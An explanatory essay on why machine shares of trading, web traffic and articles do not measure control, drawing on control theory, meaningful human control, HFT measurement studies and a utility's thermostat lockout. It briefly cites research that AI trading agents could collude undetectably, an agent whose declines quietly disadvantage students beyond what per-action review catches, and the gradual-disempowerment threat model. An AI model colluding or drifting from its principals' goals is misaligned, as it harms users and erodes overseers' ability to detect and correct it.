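# Algorithmic trading, bot traffic and machine-made content: why a large share of activity is not a share of control

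## The three figures and what people infer from them

Computer programs account for much of the activity on stock exchanges and the web. The London School of Economics' *AI and the stock market* (2025) estimates that automated systems conduct between 60% and 70% of stock market trades. Software accounted for more than 53% of all web traffic in 2025, according to the *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) from the cybersecurity company Imperva. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, puts the automated share at 57.5% of requests for web content, as Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reports. AI produced most of the text in 49.9% of new English-language articles published online in the first quarter of 2026, according to *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* from the digital marketing agency Graphite.

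Each of these figures is an activity share, meaning the fraction of counted events (trades, requests or articles) that machines carry out or produce. People often infer from them that humans have already handed control of markets, the web or public writing to AI. Whether an activity share can support that conclusion depends partly on what the machines are, and most are simpler than the word "AI" suggests.

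### Trading algorithms, bots and language models

A trading algorithm is a program that sets at least one feature of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. Much of this work is routine. If a pension fund wants to buy a million shares in one company, placing the whole order at once would drive up the price it pays. Its broker therefore uses an execution algorithm, which splits the order into several thousand small ones and places them over the day. Givry (2015) describes execution algorithms as programs that optimise how investment decisions taken elsewhere are carried out, and says that firms only later developed programs that could make the investment decisions themselves.

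Market makers also use algorithms. These firms continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and they earn the difference in price. Caroline Joly, a researcher at the Montreal think tank IRIS, gives an example in *Le high frequency trading*, a brochure from about 2013. The highest bidder for a share will pay $10.00, and the lowest asking price is $10.10. The market maker's program offers to buy at $10.04 and to sell at $10.06, and the firm earns two cents whenever an impatient seller and an impatient buyer accept those offers. Joly puts the pace at 1,500 such trades a second. This kind of trading, which relies on very fast connections, large numbers of orders and briefly held positions, is called high-frequency trading.

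None of this requires a program that learns. *Spotlight on role of automated trading amid Wall Street swoon* (Michel, 2018) describes systems that people set up to send orders in response to economic data or a central banker's remarks. Complex AI software is one of several kinds. Sources disagree about how common learning programs are. Joly writes that learning algorithms carry out most stock market transactions, but gives no separate count of them. An article in the French banking magazine Revue Banque, probably from 2019, says that algorithmic trading still relies largely on programs that learn little or not at all. Even the learning programs Joly has in mind are mostly genetic algorithms, which are far from being able to read a company's accounts and argue about them. These algorithms generate many candidate rules, keep the ones that perform best, recombine them and repeat the process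 thousands of times.

AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, have only begun to reach trading, so a figure of 60% or 70% that has built up over two decades is very little evidence about them. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that some early research suggests agents could collude in ways that are hard to detect, while other research suggests they might trade more rationally than people and so dampen bubbles.

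A bot is software that sends requests to websites without a person making each one. A search engine's crawler, for example, fetches a page, collects its links and then does the same for each linked page. A price-comparison script requests the same page from a shop's website every few minutes. Both follow fixed instructions, and Imperva names crawlers, scripts and background processes as automation that the internet has always had. The new kind, according to Imperva, is the AI agent that retrieves data, works through a task or completes a purchase on a user's behalf. Imperva's 53% figure covers all of these.

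Unlike the other two figures, the figure for new articles is almost entirely about present-day AI, specifically language models. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it then writes by making one such prediction after another, starting from a user's instruction. People still ask for the articles and put them online. Graphite describes companies that publish such text to draw visitors because paying a writer would cost hundreds of dollars.

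### From a share of activity to a claim about control

Writers often turn a share of activity into a share of control just by changing the verb. Joly opens her brochure by stating that ultra-fast computers carry out more than two thirds of the world's financial transactions. A few pages later she repeats the figure but replaces the computers with "intelligences artificielles". Her colleague Guillaume Hébert then summarised the brochure for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, writing that AI is "responsible for more than two-thirds of decision-making worldwide" on buying and selling shares.

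In fairness to Hébert, Joly does argue separately that algorithms now make the buying and selling decisions that human traders once made. But she writes that high-frequency trading still involves human intervention, which has moved from the trader to the mathematicians, physicists and engineers who build, test and adjust the programs. They must alter or replace an algorithm after a few days to a few months. Its capacity to learn is meant to keep it from acting against the investors' ultimate aim of making as much profit as possible. On Joly's account, investors still set the goal and specialists keep reworking the means, which Hébert's figure of two thirds does not reflect.

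An article from the London School of Economics makes the same inference in a single sentence. It gives the estimate that algorithms carry out 60% to 70% of trades, and takes this to mean that most trades by far are "decided by Automated Trading Systems". Two sentences later, it explains that these systems typically keep trades within a set of parameters and rules, which somebody must have defined. "Decided" is not exactly false, because the execution algorithm in the pension fund example does determine whether the next 200 shares change hands at 11:02 or 11:05. But it does not determine that the fund will own a million of them, and readers will probably take "decided" to refer to that larger decision.

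In December 2018, during a sharp fall in US share prices, The Wall Street Journal reported that roughly 85% of trading was "on autopilot—controlled by machines, models, or passive investing formulas". Peters (2018), citing the report on the financial site 24/7 Wall St., wrote that bots had driven 85% of the trading during the fall. The Journal's category was much wider than bots. A passive investing formula is typically the rule of an index fund, which buys every share in a list in proportion to the company's size. The rule is public, and savers choose the fund because of it. *Has automated trading hijacked the stock market?*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from the same year, estimates that people choosing particular companies make perhaps 10% of trades, index funds and similar investments about 40%, and computers trading on price movements the remaining half. On these estimates,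 machines do 90% of the trading if index funds are included and 50% if they are not.

Imperva, which sells protection against bots, headlines its bot count "The Internet Is No Longer Human". The evidence is a rise in bots' share of traffic from 51% to 53% in a year. Imperva adds that companies now share their systems with automated agents "that they neither fully understand nor control". This is a claim about website owners and their visitors, not about humanity and its machines, and shops never controlled their human customers either. By Imperva's own description, many of the new agents act for users, so a person may well be directing the software that the shop cannot.

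Thomas Seifert, Cloudflare's chief financial officer, expects machine traffic to grow well beyond its current share, until people are "a rounding error on the Internet", according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare chief says humans will soon be 'a rounding error'*. The article's subheading contains a fair reply: "Rounding errors don't spend money online". If people still do the spending, most commercial websites would still depend on them for revenue, even if machines sent a thousand times as many requests.

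### Why researchers want a measure, and two opposite uses of the figures

These slips matter more because one part of the debate on AI risk needs a measure of control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose the ability to direct resources and influence outcomes, without any sudden seizure of power, as AI replaces human work and judgement in the economy, culture and government. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also lists Krook, Kasirzadeh, and Ishizaki and Sugiyama among those who set out versions of the idea.

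A gradual takeover might be less obvious than a sudden one, so Kulveit and colleagues write that researchers must be able to "detect and quantify" it, though they admit that they lack an outside reference point for many of the systems concerned. Their proposed measures include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and the proportion of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI. The figures for trading, traffic and articles resemble these measures, but only loosely. For instance, Kulveit and colleagues ask about content that many people consume, whereas Graphite counts every article in its sample, whether or not anyone reads it.

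Kulveit and colleagues, the researchers most worried about a slow loss of control, don't treat the trading figure as proof of anything either. They list automated trading, along with product recommendation and logistics, as an example of the "small amount of choices" that people have delegated so far, and they hold that individual humans' decisions still guide most economic activity. They therefore regard as minor a delegation that the London School of Economics describes as machines deciding the vast majority of trades.

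Elsewhere, people use the same numbers to support two opposite arguments. The first is that machines already run the market. The World Economic Forum article asks whether automated trading has "hijacked" it, and describes half of all trading as "robots v. robots", a circular activity in which the real condition of companies is irrelevant. The second argument is that machines have done most of the trading for years without the terrible results people fear. Dhar (2018), in *Stop Blaming Computer Programs for Steep Drops in the Stock Market*, accepts that high-frequency trading makes up the majority of volume but denies that this explains sudden falls. He argues that prices lurch when everyone heads for a narrow exit at once, whether they are people or programs. Jeff Shen, who helps run the computer-driven share funds at the asset manager BlackRock, offers a milder reassurance. WTOP (2026) quotes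 him as saying that "Technology is an enabler, not a replacement" and that human judgement remains central. Shen knows these funds well, but he also has a commercial interest in promoting them.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more careful reassurance, based on how people keep control rather than on the share of activity that is automated. They cite the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, and the curbs that followed, such as circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. More generally, they argue that where a task demands superhuman speed, people are good at building narrow tools for the fast part while keeping control of the whole. Their example for that general claim is the nuclear reactor, not the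 stock exchange, so trading supports it only as far as the circuit breakers work.

Within about a year, headlines presented nearly the same estimate of AI's share of new articles in opposite ways. After an earlier Graphite study put the share just above half, TechRadar ran the headline *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*, and Agniellini (2026), a lecturer at Binghamton University, discussed the result under a title that asked whether human writing was "headed for extinction". Graphite's next study put the share at 49.9%, and Axios ran the headline *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Graphite reports that its new estimates are 3.3 percentage points lower on average because it now averages three AI detectors instead of using one. Both studies found that growth had levelled off.

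That can happen because an activity share doesn't show whether people or machines made the decisions. The pension fund's purchase counts as several thousand automated orders and no human ones, though people made the only decision the fund's members would care about. A low share can also mislead. A fund's managers might adopt whatever portfolio an AI system recommends each quarter, without discussion, and have their staff telephone the orders to a broker. The fund's algorithmic share would be zero, yet the AI system would be choosing everything the fund owned.

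*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. None of the three figures includes anyone's goals, so none can support a conclusion about control without further facts. For the pension fund, those facts are who chose the shares, whether the program's trading moved the price, whether someone at the fund could have cancelled the order at noon, and whether the fund could have bought the shares without the program.

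## Defining control before reading any figure

An activity share is the number of machine events divided by the number of all events. Much of the result is determined before counting starts, when researchers decide what counts as an event and which events belong to machines.

A household thermostat shows how much these choices matter. Suppose someone sets it to 20°C at the start of a 90-day winter and doesn't touch it again. The thermostat turns the boiler on or off 40 times a day, or 3,600 times over the winter. If any adjustment to the heating counts as an event, the machine's activity share is 3,600 out of 3,601, or 99.97%. If only choosing a temperature counts, the person made the one choice and the machine's share is zero.

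Forty switchings a day is a low figure. Honeywell Home's support page *My system turns on and off too fast. What should I do?* gives about five heating cycles an hour for a typical forced-air system, which heats a house by blowing warm air through it. Each cycle switches the heating on and off once, which makes 240 switchings over a full day. A household that changed to such a system could therefore have six times as much machine activity as before. The machine share of activity would rise from 99.97% to 99.995%, but nobody would have gained or lost any control over the temperature.

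Deciding which events belong to the machine is no easier. Suppose a person programs the thermostat to drop to 17°C every night and return to 20°C every morning, or 180 changes over the winter. One analyst might count 180 machine events, because nobody touched the thermostat at the time. Another might attribute all 180 to the person who set the schedule. The orders that a broker's execution algorithm places for a pension fund raise the same difficulty.

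### Control as setting goals and reaching them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin, Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Coleman Snell, defines control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. The definition excludes winning the lottery honestly, because nobody can do it reliably. It also excludes goals that are "a foregone conclusion", such as the sun rising. The paper distinguishes the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal. An entity can be a person, a company, a looser group such as a research community or, if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, an AI. A thermostat is only a system because it sets no goals of its own.

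On this account, an entity needs four things to be in control, and the first is the ability to set and change goals. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. The tourist can take another route, book a later flight or, if the weather at the destination is dangerous, cancel the trip. Each change gives up a smaller goal to save a larger one. A tourist who refuses to leave the planned route misses the flight and loses the holiday.

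The entity's system also needs a working control loop. It must sense its surroundings, decide what to do, intervene, and then sense again, including the effects of its intervention. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app might cut services that elderly passengers rely on, because few of them use the app. Better route-planning software wouldn't help, because the data would still leave out most of these passengers.

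A third requirement is enough capacity to deal with disturbances. Chin and colleagues call this requisite variety, a term from 1950s cybernetics. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it. So does a powerful heater whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year, or one set to save fuel by never running at full power. Many small disturbances can also exhaust a system's capacity. An organisation that easily answers one freedom of information request may miss the legal deadline if a thousand arrive together.

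Finally, the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole, at least where they affect each other. A delivery company that pays its drivers a bonus for every parcel they scan at the right address may find that a driver scans the parcels and keeps them. Goals can also clash between equals. Chin and colleagues cite two booksellers on Amazon who each used software to reprice their books. The two programs interacted on the same title and drove its price above $23 million, which made a sale impossible.

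In the booksellers' case, software carried out the repricing, yet the outcome served nobody's goals, human or machine. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without another party gaining it, simply because AI disrupts what they are trying to do, as when fabricated evidence swamps a court. People who say that humans have "handed control to AI" assume instead that control lost by one party must pass to another. If a control share is the degree to which outcomes follow one party's goals rather than another's, the shares of all the parties need not add up to 100%. There is also no agreed unit for stating them.

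Control can also fail at one level and survive at another. The Titanic could probably have sailed on to New York with four watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most passengers would probably have achieved the more important goal of surviving. People often give up low-level control on purpose. A shepherd uses a dog to move a flock without directing each sheep, and a delivery company leaves the driving to its drivers. Chin and colleagues conclude that any claim about control has to specify who has it and at what level. A machine's share of activity may therefore be close to 100% at the bottom of such a hierarchy both when a person remains in control at the top and when a failure at the bottom is about to end that control.

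A weakness of their definition is that a person can satisfy it by wanting less. A job seeker who gives up applying and claims unemployment benefits has, in their terms, re-set a goal, which they generally treat as a way to keep control. They partly deal with this by counting it as a failure when someone replaces good goals with worse ones, such as goals that endanger something more important. But somebody then has to judge which goals are worse, and the definition offers only limited help with that.

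### Meaningful human control

Another line of thought concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase that Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. They note that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed a philosophical account of it with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

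A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A run of good results is therefore weak evidence of control, because the system may be responding to something that happens to coincide with what people want.

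Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, so it is outside meaningful human control.

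Neither condition depends on how often people act. Someone whose only job is to press a button when a light goes on is "in the loop" but may control very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can also be in control without being close to the action in space or time. The household that set its thermostat to 20°C in November still meets both conditions in January, because the boiler would have run less if the household had wanted 17°C, and someone in the house knows what the thermostat does.

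The same case can count as control on one account but not on the other. When a heater can't keep up with a blizzard, the household loses control in Chin and colleagues' sense because it can't reach its goal, but it is still clear who is responsible for the heating. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow that a system may be under meaningful human control while it serves bad ends. Their example is a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. The reasons a system tracks can also be those of its designers or of legislators rather than those of its user. So even when humans are in control of a system, that may be little comfort to the people it affects.

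AI agents make tracking harder to check. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasons close to an action, such as a diary clash, from distant ones, such as a commitment to mentor students. They imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. It has a sound reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week it disproportionately turns down students, whose requests tend to come at short notice. A count of the agent's actions would not reveal this pattern, and someone who checked the refusals one at a time would probably approve them all.

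Baum and colleagues want the research leader to set the agent's purposes, its limits and the conditions for handing a decision back to her before it starts, and to inspect the pattern of its actions afterwards. They don't conclude that she should check more of the individual actions, because that would defeat the purpose of having the agent. If they are right, a person who makes very few of the decisions can still have a great deal of control, provided that she actually inspects the pattern.

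Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises the difficulty for the tracking condition that reasons don't always favour a single action. A household that cares about both comfort and cost may have no decisive reason to prefer 20°C to 19°C. A machine that responds perfectly to the household's reasons would still have to choose a temperature, and tracking alone can't determine which.

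### Changing the goal and changing the activity

The counterfactual test can be applied to the thermostat by changing the setting and the switching separately. If the person lowers the setting from 20°C to 17°C, the room ends up three degrees cooler. If the setting stays at 20°C but an installer adjusts the thermostat so that the boiler runs in shorter bursts, switching 80 times a day instead of 40, the room stays at about 20°C and only the small rise and fall around that temperature changes. Honeywell Home states that its thermostats are designed to keep within 1°F (a little over 0.5°C) of the chosen temperature. The switching pattern can therefore move the temperature by about half a degree either way, while the person can move it as far as the boiler allows, so one adjustment out of 3,601 almost entirely determines how warm the room is.

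This is true only while the thermostat works. If it stopped switching the boiler on in January, the room would cool towards the outdoor temperature, whatever the household wanted. The household controls the temperature but depends on the thermostat to do so.

In Colorado, smart thermostats kept working as usual while control of their target temperature passed from customers to a utility. At the end of August 2022, a power plant unit failed during a heatwave, and Xcel Energy took over the thermostats of about 22,000 customers, according to KOA's *Power Company Took Over Customers' Thermostats Due To Energy Emergency* (2022). All of them had joined a programme that paid them to let Xcel adjust their settings. They could normally override an adjustment, but this time Xcel blocked overrides, for the first time in the programme's six years. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of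 thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that the lockout lasted for hours. Tony Talarico found his partner's thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and some customers reported 88°F (31°C) at home.

The thermostats presumably kept switching the air conditioning automatically that afternoon, as on any other day, so the machines' share of activity would not have looked unusual. Yet the households had lost control of the temperature to a company, and hence to other people. The machines mattered because they allowed Xcel to do this in thousands of homes at once. Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, told Denver7 that customers had volunteered and agreed to give up some control to make the electricity system more reliable. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the households lost control at the level of the living room to help keep it at the level of the grid. Talarico replied that he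 had never known he could be locked out, which makes his agreement less meaningful.

### Five questions to ask about a figure

The thermostat and the two accounts of control suggest five questions to ask about any activity share:

1. Who sets the goal that the machines serve?
2. What does the activity change on net?
3. Can people stop it in time?
4. Can they undo what it has done?
5. Could they do without it?

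Any account of who sets the goal should specify which people set it. In Colorado, people set the goal before, during and after the lockout, but not the same people throughout.

An activity's net effect is the difference between the outcome and what would have happened without it. Much activity cancels out, as when the thermostat follows every "on" with an "off". Even a large amount of new automation can have little effect on the outcome that people hoped it would change. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments in which a random subset of households received smart thermostats. Eighteen months of energy data, with more than 16 million readings, showed little evidence of a statistically significant effect on energy use. The thermostats may still have changed how comfortable the homes were, so the finding applies only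 to energy use.

Stopping a machine in time requires a working off switch, and people who know about it and can reach it before the damage occurs. *Nudgeable, to a degree*, a study of thermostat settings in university residence halls, found that some residents had working controls but left the default temperature alone because they didn't believe they could change it. Talarico knew about his override but found that it no longer worked, so he couldn't choose the temperature either.

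Stopping an effect matters more when people can't undo it. An overheated room cools once someone opens a window, so it hardly matters if nobody notices for an hour. If the heating fails overnight and the pipes burst, turning it back on in the morning won't mend them. Chin and colleagues make the same distinction with a lorry that skids on a wet road. The driver may recover and arrive safely, or the skid may end in a fatal crash, after which the driver can't regain control.

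The fifth and last question is about dependence. A person could switch a boiler on and off by hand 40 times a day for a weekend, but hardly for a whole winter. Chin and colleagues warn that people may lose skills after long use of AI assistance, and that organisations may cut staff in the false belief that AI can replace them. Either would make it harder to manage with the machine turned off. An off switch gives people little control if they can't manage without the machine, so a reassuring answer to the third question may be worth little unless the answer to this one is reassuring too.

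### A simple formula and where it fails

These answers don't add up to a number that could stand beside an activity share. Someone who wanted such a number might ask how much of the variation in an outcome each party's goals explain. Let Y be the outcome, G the goal of one party, and C that party's control share:

C = Var(E(Y | G)) / Var(Y)

Var(Y), the variance of Y, measures how much the outcome varies over many cases. The numerator measures how much the average outcome varies with the party's goal. If the outcome depends only on that goal, C is 1. If the average outcome is the same whatever the party wants, C is 0. The formula is an illustration, not a published measure of control.

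Suppose the temperatures chosen in a large number of similar homes have a standard deviation of 2°C, and hence a variance of 4. Switching moves each room's actual temperature by up to 0.56°C either way, with every value in that range equally likely, which adds a variance of 0.56² ÷ 3, or about 0.1. If nothing else affects the temperature, and the switching is independent of the setting, the households' control share is 4 ÷ 4.1, or roughly 97.5%. The thermostats make 99.97% of the adjustments, but they have no goals for the remaining 2.5% of the variation to reflect. If a utility then locked all the thermostats at one temperature, the households' control share would fall to zero, although the activity share would hardly change.

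The result depends heavily on which outcome the analyst chooses. If Y is the number of times the boiler starts each day, the weather and the installer's settings may explain most of the variation, and the households' preferences much less. The same homes would then seem largely outside their occupants' control. Similarly, a stock market analyst could get very different results for the price of a share at 11:02 than for the ownership of the company at the end of the year.

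The formula also measures how much outcomes vary with people's goals, not whether people get what they want. If every household wants 20°C and gets it, the households' control share is zero, because goals that don't vary can't explain any variation. If a faulty thermostat made the room colder whenever someone asked for more heat, the temperature would still depend on the household's goal, so the household could score close to 100% while getting the opposite of what it wanted.

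A more serious omission is influence over the goals themselves. *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees* describes a randomised experiment that changed the default thermostat temperature in an office building during the heating season and tracked the settings employees chose over six weeks. Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen setting by an average of 0.38°C, and the researchers attributed 65% of that effect to the occupants' behaviour. A 1°C cut led to a larger reduction than a 2°C cut, perhaps because people noticed the bigger change and reversed it. The default had less effect on occupants who had adjusted their thermostats more readily before the experiment.

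Many of these employees may have had no strong preference between temperatures half a degree apart, as in the cases Kozlovski describes, so the default could decide which one they chose. If someone entered their chosen settings into the formula as their goals, the employees would get all the credit for the resulting temperatures and whoever chose the default would get none. The researchers could detect the default's influence because they changed the default themselves and watched what people did next. A log of who had adjusted each thermostat would have recorded only the employees' own choices.

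## How the algorithmic share of equity trading is measured

The measured algorithmic share of equity trading depends on which trades the analyst classifies as algorithmic, whether they count money, trades or orders, and how they identify high-frequency trading (HFT) in the records.

### What EU law counts

ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021), from the EU's financial markets regulator, sets out EU law's broad definition of algorithmic trading. Trading counts as algorithmic if a program decides even one thing about an order, which can be whether to place it, its timing, price or size, or what happens to it once it reaches the exchange. Programs that only forward orders to an exchange, or that confirm and process trades afterwards, don't count.

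When a broker's execution algorithm times a pension fund's orders, all of those orders therefore count as algorithmic. But a program that chooses which company's shares to buy may not count. ESMA has told firms that software which only alerts a trader to an investment opportunity is not algorithmic trading, as long as no algorithm then executes the order. A fund whose staff phoned in every trade an AI system recommended could therefore legally have an algorithmic share of zero.

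The rules also cover only trading on exchanges and similar venues, which leaves out trades that some banks and trading firms make directly with clients at prices their software generates. In 2021 ESMA saw merit in extending the definition to firms that do this systematically. Most of the banks and brokers that responded disagreed, arguing that such quotes create risks only for the firm that issues them.

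The test for HFT is stricter. The firm must use infrastructure that reduces delays, such as co-location (placing its servers next to the exchange's). Its system must start, generate, route or execute orders without a person intervening in each one. It must also send an average of at least two messages a second in one security, or four a second across all securities on a venue, where messages are orders, quotes and cancellations. Only securities with a liquid market count. Two messages a second comes to about 61,000 over a trading day of eight and a half hours.

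The legal definition does not depend on what the firm does with the shares it buys. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) lists the features researchers usually look for, including trading with the firm's own money, holding shares very briefly and ending the day with almost none. A bank that ran very fast algorithms for its clients might meet the legal definition without fitting the researchers' description.

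### One month of European trading

Bouveret and colleagues carried out their study for ESMA before the EU had set its message thresholds. They collected data on 100 shares from nine EU countries, traded on 12 venues in May 2013. The data contained about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages. They used two methods to identify HFT.

One method classified firms by their main business. The researchers labelled 20 of the 394 trading groups as HFT firms, based on company websites, newspaper articles, industry events and sometimes conversations with supervisors. They then counted all of those 20 groups' trading, and no one else's, as HFT.

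The other method looked at how long orders lasted. If the quickest tenth of a firm's order changes and cancellations in a share took less than 100 milliseconds, all of the firm's trading in that share counted as HFT. A firm could therefore count as a high-frequency trader in one share but not in another.

| Method of identifying HFT | Share of value traded | Share of trades | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
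| Firm's main business | 24% | 30% | 58% |
| How briefly orders last | 43% | 49% | 76% |

A writer could have cited the same study to put high-frequency trading at about a quarter, about half or about three quarters of European share trading that month.

The two methods differ mainly in how they treat investment banks, which accounted for 61% of the value traded. The first method counted none of the banks' trading as HFT, because HFT isn't their main business. The second counted bank trading equal to 22% of the total value, along with 2% from other firms, but excluded 5% that HFT firms had traded too slowly to qualify. The HFT share is therefore 24% under the first method and 43% under the second.

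Bouveret and colleagues treat the first result as a lower bound and the second as a likely upper bound. The second is probably too high because a bank may have one desk trading quickly for itself and another buying slowly for clients. If the fast desk cancels enough orders quickly, the method also counts the slow desk's purchases of the same share as HFT. Auctions, such as those exchanges hold at the end of the day, provide some evidence of this. The 20 HFT firms largely avoided them, accounting for only 3% of the value traded there, but the order-lifetime method put HFT at 32%.

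The choice of 100 milliseconds also matters, since no rule determines where HFT begins. HFT's share of value traded would have been 37% with a limit of 50 milliseconds and 60% with a limit of 500 milliseconds.

The bounds are even less dependable for individual exchanges. On the Italian exchange, the supposed upper bound, 20% of value, was below the lower bound of 25%. On the Spanish exchange, HFT's share was zero by the first method, because none of the 20 firms was a direct member, and 32% by the second. In Dublin, HFT made up 8% of value by the first method and 87% of orders by the second.

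Counting orders raises the share under both methods because most orders never lead to a trade. Suppose a market maker is offering to sell a share at $10.06 and the price of similar shares falls slightly. Its program cancels the offer and makes a new one at $10.05, and may do this dozens of times before anyone accepts. In the May 2013 data there were about 43 messages for every trade. The HFT firms placed 58% of orders but made 30% of trades, so they placed roughly three times as many orders per trade as everyone else. If they had updated their offers twice as often, their share of orders would have risen further even if no more shares had been traded.

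The HFT firms' trades were also about a quarter smaller on average, so their share of value is lower than their share of trades. Of the three measures, value best shows how much money moves through these firms, but it still counts a share twice if a market maker buys it and sells it a second later.

Counting all trading by firms that used co-location gives a much higher share, about 75% of the value traded. Bouveret and colleagues reject this measure as a proxy for HFT because brokers also use co-location to get better prices for their clients.

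Each trade also has a buyer and a seller, which makes "the share of trades by machines" ambiguous. Suppose programs place 60% of the buy orders and 60% of the sell orders that lead to trades, and that buyers and sellers are matched at random. Programs would then be on both sides of 36% of trades and on at least one side of 84%. A headline could give the machine share of this market as 36%, 60% or 84%.

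### Later figures for Europe and India

For its 2021 review, ESMA collected quarterly totals for 2018 and 2019 from 52 trading venues in 24 countries. HFT made up around 60% of share trading volume and was fairly stable over the period. This figure is not directly comparable with the 43% for 2013, because the venues and shares were different and the EU's legal definition had come into force in between. Some growth is plausible, but the 2013 data would also have produced 60% if Bouveret and colleagues had set their limit at half a second.

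ESMA's figures for other markets show that little can be inferred from shares alone. At the end of 2019, people still made about 70% of derivatives trades without algorithms. Bond trading was almost entirely non-algorithmic until around the middle of that year, but algorithms other than HFT accounted for about 80% of it in the third quarter. This jump may partly reflect a change in what the venues reported.

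The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM, 2023) reports that algorithmic trading made up 74% of transactions on Dutch capital markets, most of it by foreign firms. This is higher than ESMA's 60% but doesn't contradict it, because ESMA's figure is a share of volume and covers only HFT.

India has a data series from a single exchange, which is more useful for tracking change. The National Stock Exchange of India defines automated trading as the use of software that generates orders and sends them to the exchange when specified conditions are met, with no need for manual entry. This seems narrower than the EU definition. If someone typed in an order and a program then adjusted its price, the order would be algorithmic in the EU but perhaps not in India.

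Patnaik, Singhvi and colleagues (2026) report in the exchange's monthly review, *Market Pulse*, that algorithms accounted for 39% of turnover in its cash market, where investors trade the shares themselves, in the financial year 2014–15. The share was 51% in 2019–20, 55% in both 2024–25 and 2025–26, and 57% from April to June 2026. In that quarter, it was 73% for futures on individual shares and 51% for futures on share indices.

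Non-algorithmic trading in the cash market more than quadrupled between 2014–15 and 2025–26, before adjusting for inflation, even though its share of turnover fell from 61% to 45%. It grew from about 26 trillion rupees to about 117 trillion as total turnover rose from 43 trillion to 261 trillion. Over the same period, orders from mobile phones rose from 1% of turnover to 21%, and orders from co-located servers rose from 22% to 39%. Algorithms gained share while many more people were using the market, so the percentages do not show that algorithms drove human traders out.

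*Trading with machine*, an editorial in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, put the algorithmic share of cash trades at roughly 54% by value at the end of February 2025. Its headline said that algorithms "now dominate all parts" of financial markets, a strong description of a 54% share. The editorial also said that people accounted for most cash trading by value until 2023–24. However, the exchange's own series puts the algorithmic share at 51% in 2019–20. The editorial's statement can be true only if that share later fell below half or the two figures come from different methods.

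### American figures and old numbers

People often say that algorithmic trading makes up 60% to 75% of US equity trading and that high-frequency trading (HFT) makes up "about half". Both figures could be right, because HFT is only a part of algorithmic trading. But neither is easy to check, since they rarely come with a definition, a date and a dataset.

WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts HFT at "just over half of all trading volume" in US shares but gives no source beside the number. Readers can't tell whether the figure includes HFT by investment banks, which accounted for most of the gap between the European estimates. "About half" is best treated as a rough estimate of unknown age until someone produces a count that readers can inspect.

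The same sentence in the WatersTechnology article states that HFT "now" represents 24% to 43% of trading in Europe. Bouveret and colleagues calculated those two bounds for value traded in May 2013. The article presents one month's range as current and places it next to a US figure that may measure something else. By number of trades, the upper bound for Europe that month was 49%, which is also about half, but readers of the article would naturally conclude that HFT was more common in America.

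An older AFM estimate, reported by Mondo Visione, put HFT at 30% to 40% of European financial markets. Nobody could say how much of the rise across this estimate, the 2013 range and ESMA's 60% came from changes in method.

### How much of this trading uses machine learning

None of the figures so far distinguishes programs that learn from programs that follow fixed rules. The most detailed evidence on this comes from 2022, when the AFM surveyed and interviewed Dutch firms that trade at high speed with their own money. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* reports that 80% to 100% of these firms' algorithms for trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component.

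In most cases that component only predicted a price. The AFM gives the example of a program that sends a buy order whenever it predicts that a share's price will be higher one second from now. In an older version, experienced traders might have written the rule for that prediction, such as "the price will keep rising if it has risen more than 1% in the past ten seconds". In the newer version, a model trained on past data makes the prediction from up to a thousand inputs. The rest of the program is the same, and programmers still fix in advance how it uses the prediction to send, change or cancel orders.

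The models mostly used recent price movements and the state of the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. They did not analyse the companies whose shares they traded. Some were neural networks, and others were linear regressions, a statistical technique that long predates computers.

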